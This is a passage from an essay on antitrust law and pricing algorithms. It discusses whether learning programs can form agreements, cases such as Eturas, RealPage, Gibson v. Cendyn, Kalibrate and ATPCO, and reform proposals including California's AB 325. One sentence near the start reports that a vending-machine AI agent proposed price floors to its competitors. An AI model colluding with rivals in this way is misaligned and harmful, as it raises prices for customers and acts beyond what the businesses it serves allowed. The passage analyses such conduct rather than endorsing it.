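Harrington's two managers, who bought their learning programs independently, have no agreement under either test, because they never communicated and neither expected anything of the other. An agreement can't be found in the programs either, for reasons that have little to do with whether machines have minds. Suppose an investigator proves that both programs follow a reward–punishment scheme, and that each wants its rival to charge 8 as a means to profit. Two human shopkeepers could come to have the same wants by watching the prices in each other's windows, and American courts would not punish them for it. California's AB 316 stops a firm from using its program's autonomy as a defence, but the accuser still has to prove an agreement.

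The position might be different if the programs sent each other messages. Language-model agents can do this, and the vending-machine agent that proposed price floors to its competitors did. Companies are already liable for some agreements that their employees make against orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an American appeals court upheld a hotel company's conviction after its purchasing agent joined a boycott of suppliers, although his superiors had told him not to. If a court treated an AI agent's messages the same way, it could find that two shops had made an agreement even though both owners had forbidden it. Like the UNCITRAL model law, the court would be deciding whose acts the messages were, and it could do so without deciding who wanted the high prices.

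### Rivals that use the same program

Most litigation over pricing software involves competitors who buy the same service from one supplier, and the dispute is over whether doing so amounted to an understanding with each other. Lawyers picture a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and its ordinary contract with each customer as a spoke. To prove that the customers fixed prices together, someone has to show that the wheel also has a rim, which is an understanding among the customers themselves.

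| Case | What the rivals shared | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eturas (Lithuania) | A booking system that capped discounts | The EU's top court ruled in January 2016 |
| RealPage (US rents) | Software that allegedly used landlords' private lease data | Federal suit settled; several states were still suing in June 2026 |
| *Gibson v. Cendyn* (Las Vegas hotels) | Software that recommended room rates | Dismissed; an appeals court upheld this in August 2025 |
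| Kalibrate (Californian fuel) | Software that allegedly used stations' private cost and sales data | Filed in June 2026; no reported ruling |
| ATPCO (US air fares) | A hub that allegedly passed on private fare data | Two proposed class actions from autumn 2026 |

Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. In 2009 its administrator sent them a message through the system announcing that discounts on online bookings would be limited to 3 per cent, and the software then applied the limit. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

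The Court of Justice of the European Union held that an agency that knew what the message said could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice. The agency could rebut this by showing, for example, that it had publicly objected, reported the limit to the authorities, or consistently given larger discounts. But sending a message doesn't prove that anyone read it, so a court couldn't infer knowledge from that alone. Although the software treated every agency identically, one agency could have broken the law while another with the same capped discount had not, depending on what their staff knew.

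In 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave the company private information about their leases, that the software used it to recommend rents to their rivals, and that everyone involved understood the benefit. The complaint quoted RealPage's remark that "a rising tide raises all ships". If the allegations are right, a wish for higher rents is easy to find, because RealPage advertised higher rents and its customers paid to get them. RealPage denied breaking the law.

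The department announced a settlement of the federal case in November 2025, before any verdict. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed that its software would not use competitors' private data when recommending rents. The company may train the software on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that had discouraged rent cuts, and to accept a monitor. Like Meta's settlement over housing ads, this one changes what a system does without establishing what anybody intended. In a separate class action, more than two dozen landlords and property managers agreed in 2025 to pay over $141 million. ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026) reports that some state attorneys general were still pursuing RealPage and numerous property managers in June.

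*Gibson v. Cendyn* shows how much it matters whether competitors agreed with each other. Guests sued several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same software for recommending room rates. A trial judge found no plausible agreement among the hotels, and on appeal the guests dropped that claim and argued instead that each hotel's licence with Cendyn restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the licences let each hotel set its own prices and didn't require it to accept a recommendation. Rivals may therefore choose the same adviser independently, even if prices rise as a result, though the guests did not claim on appeal that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another.

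The fuel case looks designed to avoid that outcome. Drivers in California filed it on 22 June 2026 against Kalibrate, a British supplier of pricing software, and 14 gas station chains, according to The News International's *California lawsuit accuses gas stations of using AI to fix fuel prices* (2026). They allege that the chains handed over their confidential data and their pricing decisions. Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices* also treats this as the central allegation. According to ABC News, the drivers also say that Kalibrate warned customers that undercutting would set off a "downward spiral" and gave them a "restoration" tool that helps nearly all the stations in an area raise prices at about the same time.

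If that description is accurate, the tool resembles the overnight reset that the first shoe shop switched on, except that the rivals all bought it from one seller. The alleged warning about a downward spiral would also make this case different from the Q-learning experiments, where no one told the programs about price wars. The drivers would still have to show that the stations reached an understanding with each other. Each station could have taken Kalibrate's advice because it was good advice for a station whose rivals were taking it too. The suit cites research that found price increases averaging about 6 cents a gallon, and up to 30 cents where many stations use such software, but either an agreement or separate decisions could produce increases like these.

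Another suit followed in the east of the country. It accuses Wawa and other chains of an "illegal price-fixing scheme" involving AI pricing software, according to *Wawa among gas station chains accused of using AI* (Hurley, 2 December 2026).

The air fare cases may involve the least automation of all. The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO) collects and distributes fares for the industry. According to Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*, two ticket buyers allege that Delta, United, American and other airlines kept fares high by sharing private information about their dynamic pricing through ATPCO's revamped data hub. ch-aviation's *US airlines face two fare-fixing class actions* reports two such suits and lists an ATPCO subsidiary, 3Victors, among the defendants. The Justice Department sued ATPCO and eight airlines in 1992, alleging that the airlines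 negotiated by posting future fares on ATPCO's system and then withdrawing or changing them. The airlines settled. In the 1992 case, the computers carried messages that people wrote for other people. If the new allegations are true, each airline's pricing program could react to its rivals' plans without anyone writing a message, and the plaintiffs would have to find the agreement in the decision to share the data.

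### Proposals to close the gap

Harrington would outlaw certain pricing algorithms. He argues that courts look for communication between people because they can't see the strategy in a manager's head. A program's strategy is in its code and stored numbers, so an investigator can inspect it or test it by feeding in made-up prices and recording the response. Researchers would first train programs in simulated markets and identify properties that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. The law would then forbid programs with those properties, whatever the firm knew or intended.

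This proposal gives the most weight to a program's own dispositions. An authority would ask what the program would do if a rival undercut it, much as someone applying the dispositional view would, and would hold the firm responsible for that disposition. This doesn't show that the program wants anything in a philosophically interesting sense, since a safety inspector can also ask what a brake would do on a wet road.

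Deciding which properties to forbid is difficult. A program that cuts its price after a rival does may be punishing the rival or just competing with it, and the experiments with Q-learners show how hard it is to tell which. Banchio and Mantegazza's coupled programs would pass an inspection for punishment even though they keep prices high. Reading a learning program's code may not help either, because the code describes how the program learns, while what it has learned may be stored in millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Firms would also need a way to find out in advance whether their program was legal, but a test they could easily use in advance might also be easy to train a program to pass.

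Another approach would broaden what counts as an agreement. Richard Posner argued in *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969) that tacit collusion is already a kind of agreement, because a seller who raises her price makes an offer that her rivals accept by raising theirs. Michal Gal (2019), in *Algorithms as Illegal Agreements*, applies a related idea to software. She lists choices that could count as evidence against a firm, such as using the same algorithm as its rivals when better ones are available, or making its algorithm easy for them to read. People make these choices, so a court could examine them without a theory of what the program wants. The finding that Q-learners colluded when both firms used the same algorithm and settings gives some support to her focus on such choices.

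The classic objection to outlawing tacit collusion is Donald Turner's 1962 argument that a court couldn't sensibly order a seller to ignore her rivals' reactions, since she can hardly set a price without considering them. His objection is weaker for software, because a court could order a firm to leave rivals' past prices out of a program's inputs or to have it optimize only for immediate profit. Neither order would be sure to help customers, though. Programs that optimize only for immediate profit can still reach high prices, and a program without data on rivals' prices may be slow to match a discount. Posner himself, as a judge in a 2015 case about text-message prices, wrote that tacit collusion does not violate the Sherman Act, so American courts would be unlikely to outlaw it without new legislation.

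Lawmakers could also judge a pricing arrangement by how it is built, regardless of intent. They might ask whether rivals' private data go into one program, whether its customers can easily reject a recommended price, and whether it makes raising a price easier than cutting one. The terms of the RealPage settlement work this way, and the approach resembles the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose. Courts would not have to look for a state of mind that may not exist. But the approach would also catch some harmless services, since a hotel might use pooled data to find that it should charge less on a quiet Tuesday. It also requires a shared structure to examine. Two shops whose programs were trained separately on public prices have none, unless the law treats the market itself as the structure and penalizes them for having only one competitor.

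California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it forbids coercing someone into adopting the price that the algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier to bring complaints under the state's antitrust law, which need only make an agreement plausible and don't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

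Critics worry that the easier standard will lead to lawsuits against ordinary pricing software, and that a court might mistake a supplier's persistent sales pitch for coercion. On the other hand, the law doesn't change the legal position of Harrington's managers. Nobody conspired with them or coerced them, and that would be true even if they had happened to buy the same program.

The Kalibrate suit relies on AB 325 but may not be a clear test of it. The drivers sued in a federal court, which may apply the stricter federal standard for complaints. They also want to represent everyone who has bought fuel at the stations since June 2022, but AB 325 was not in force for the first three and a half years of that period.
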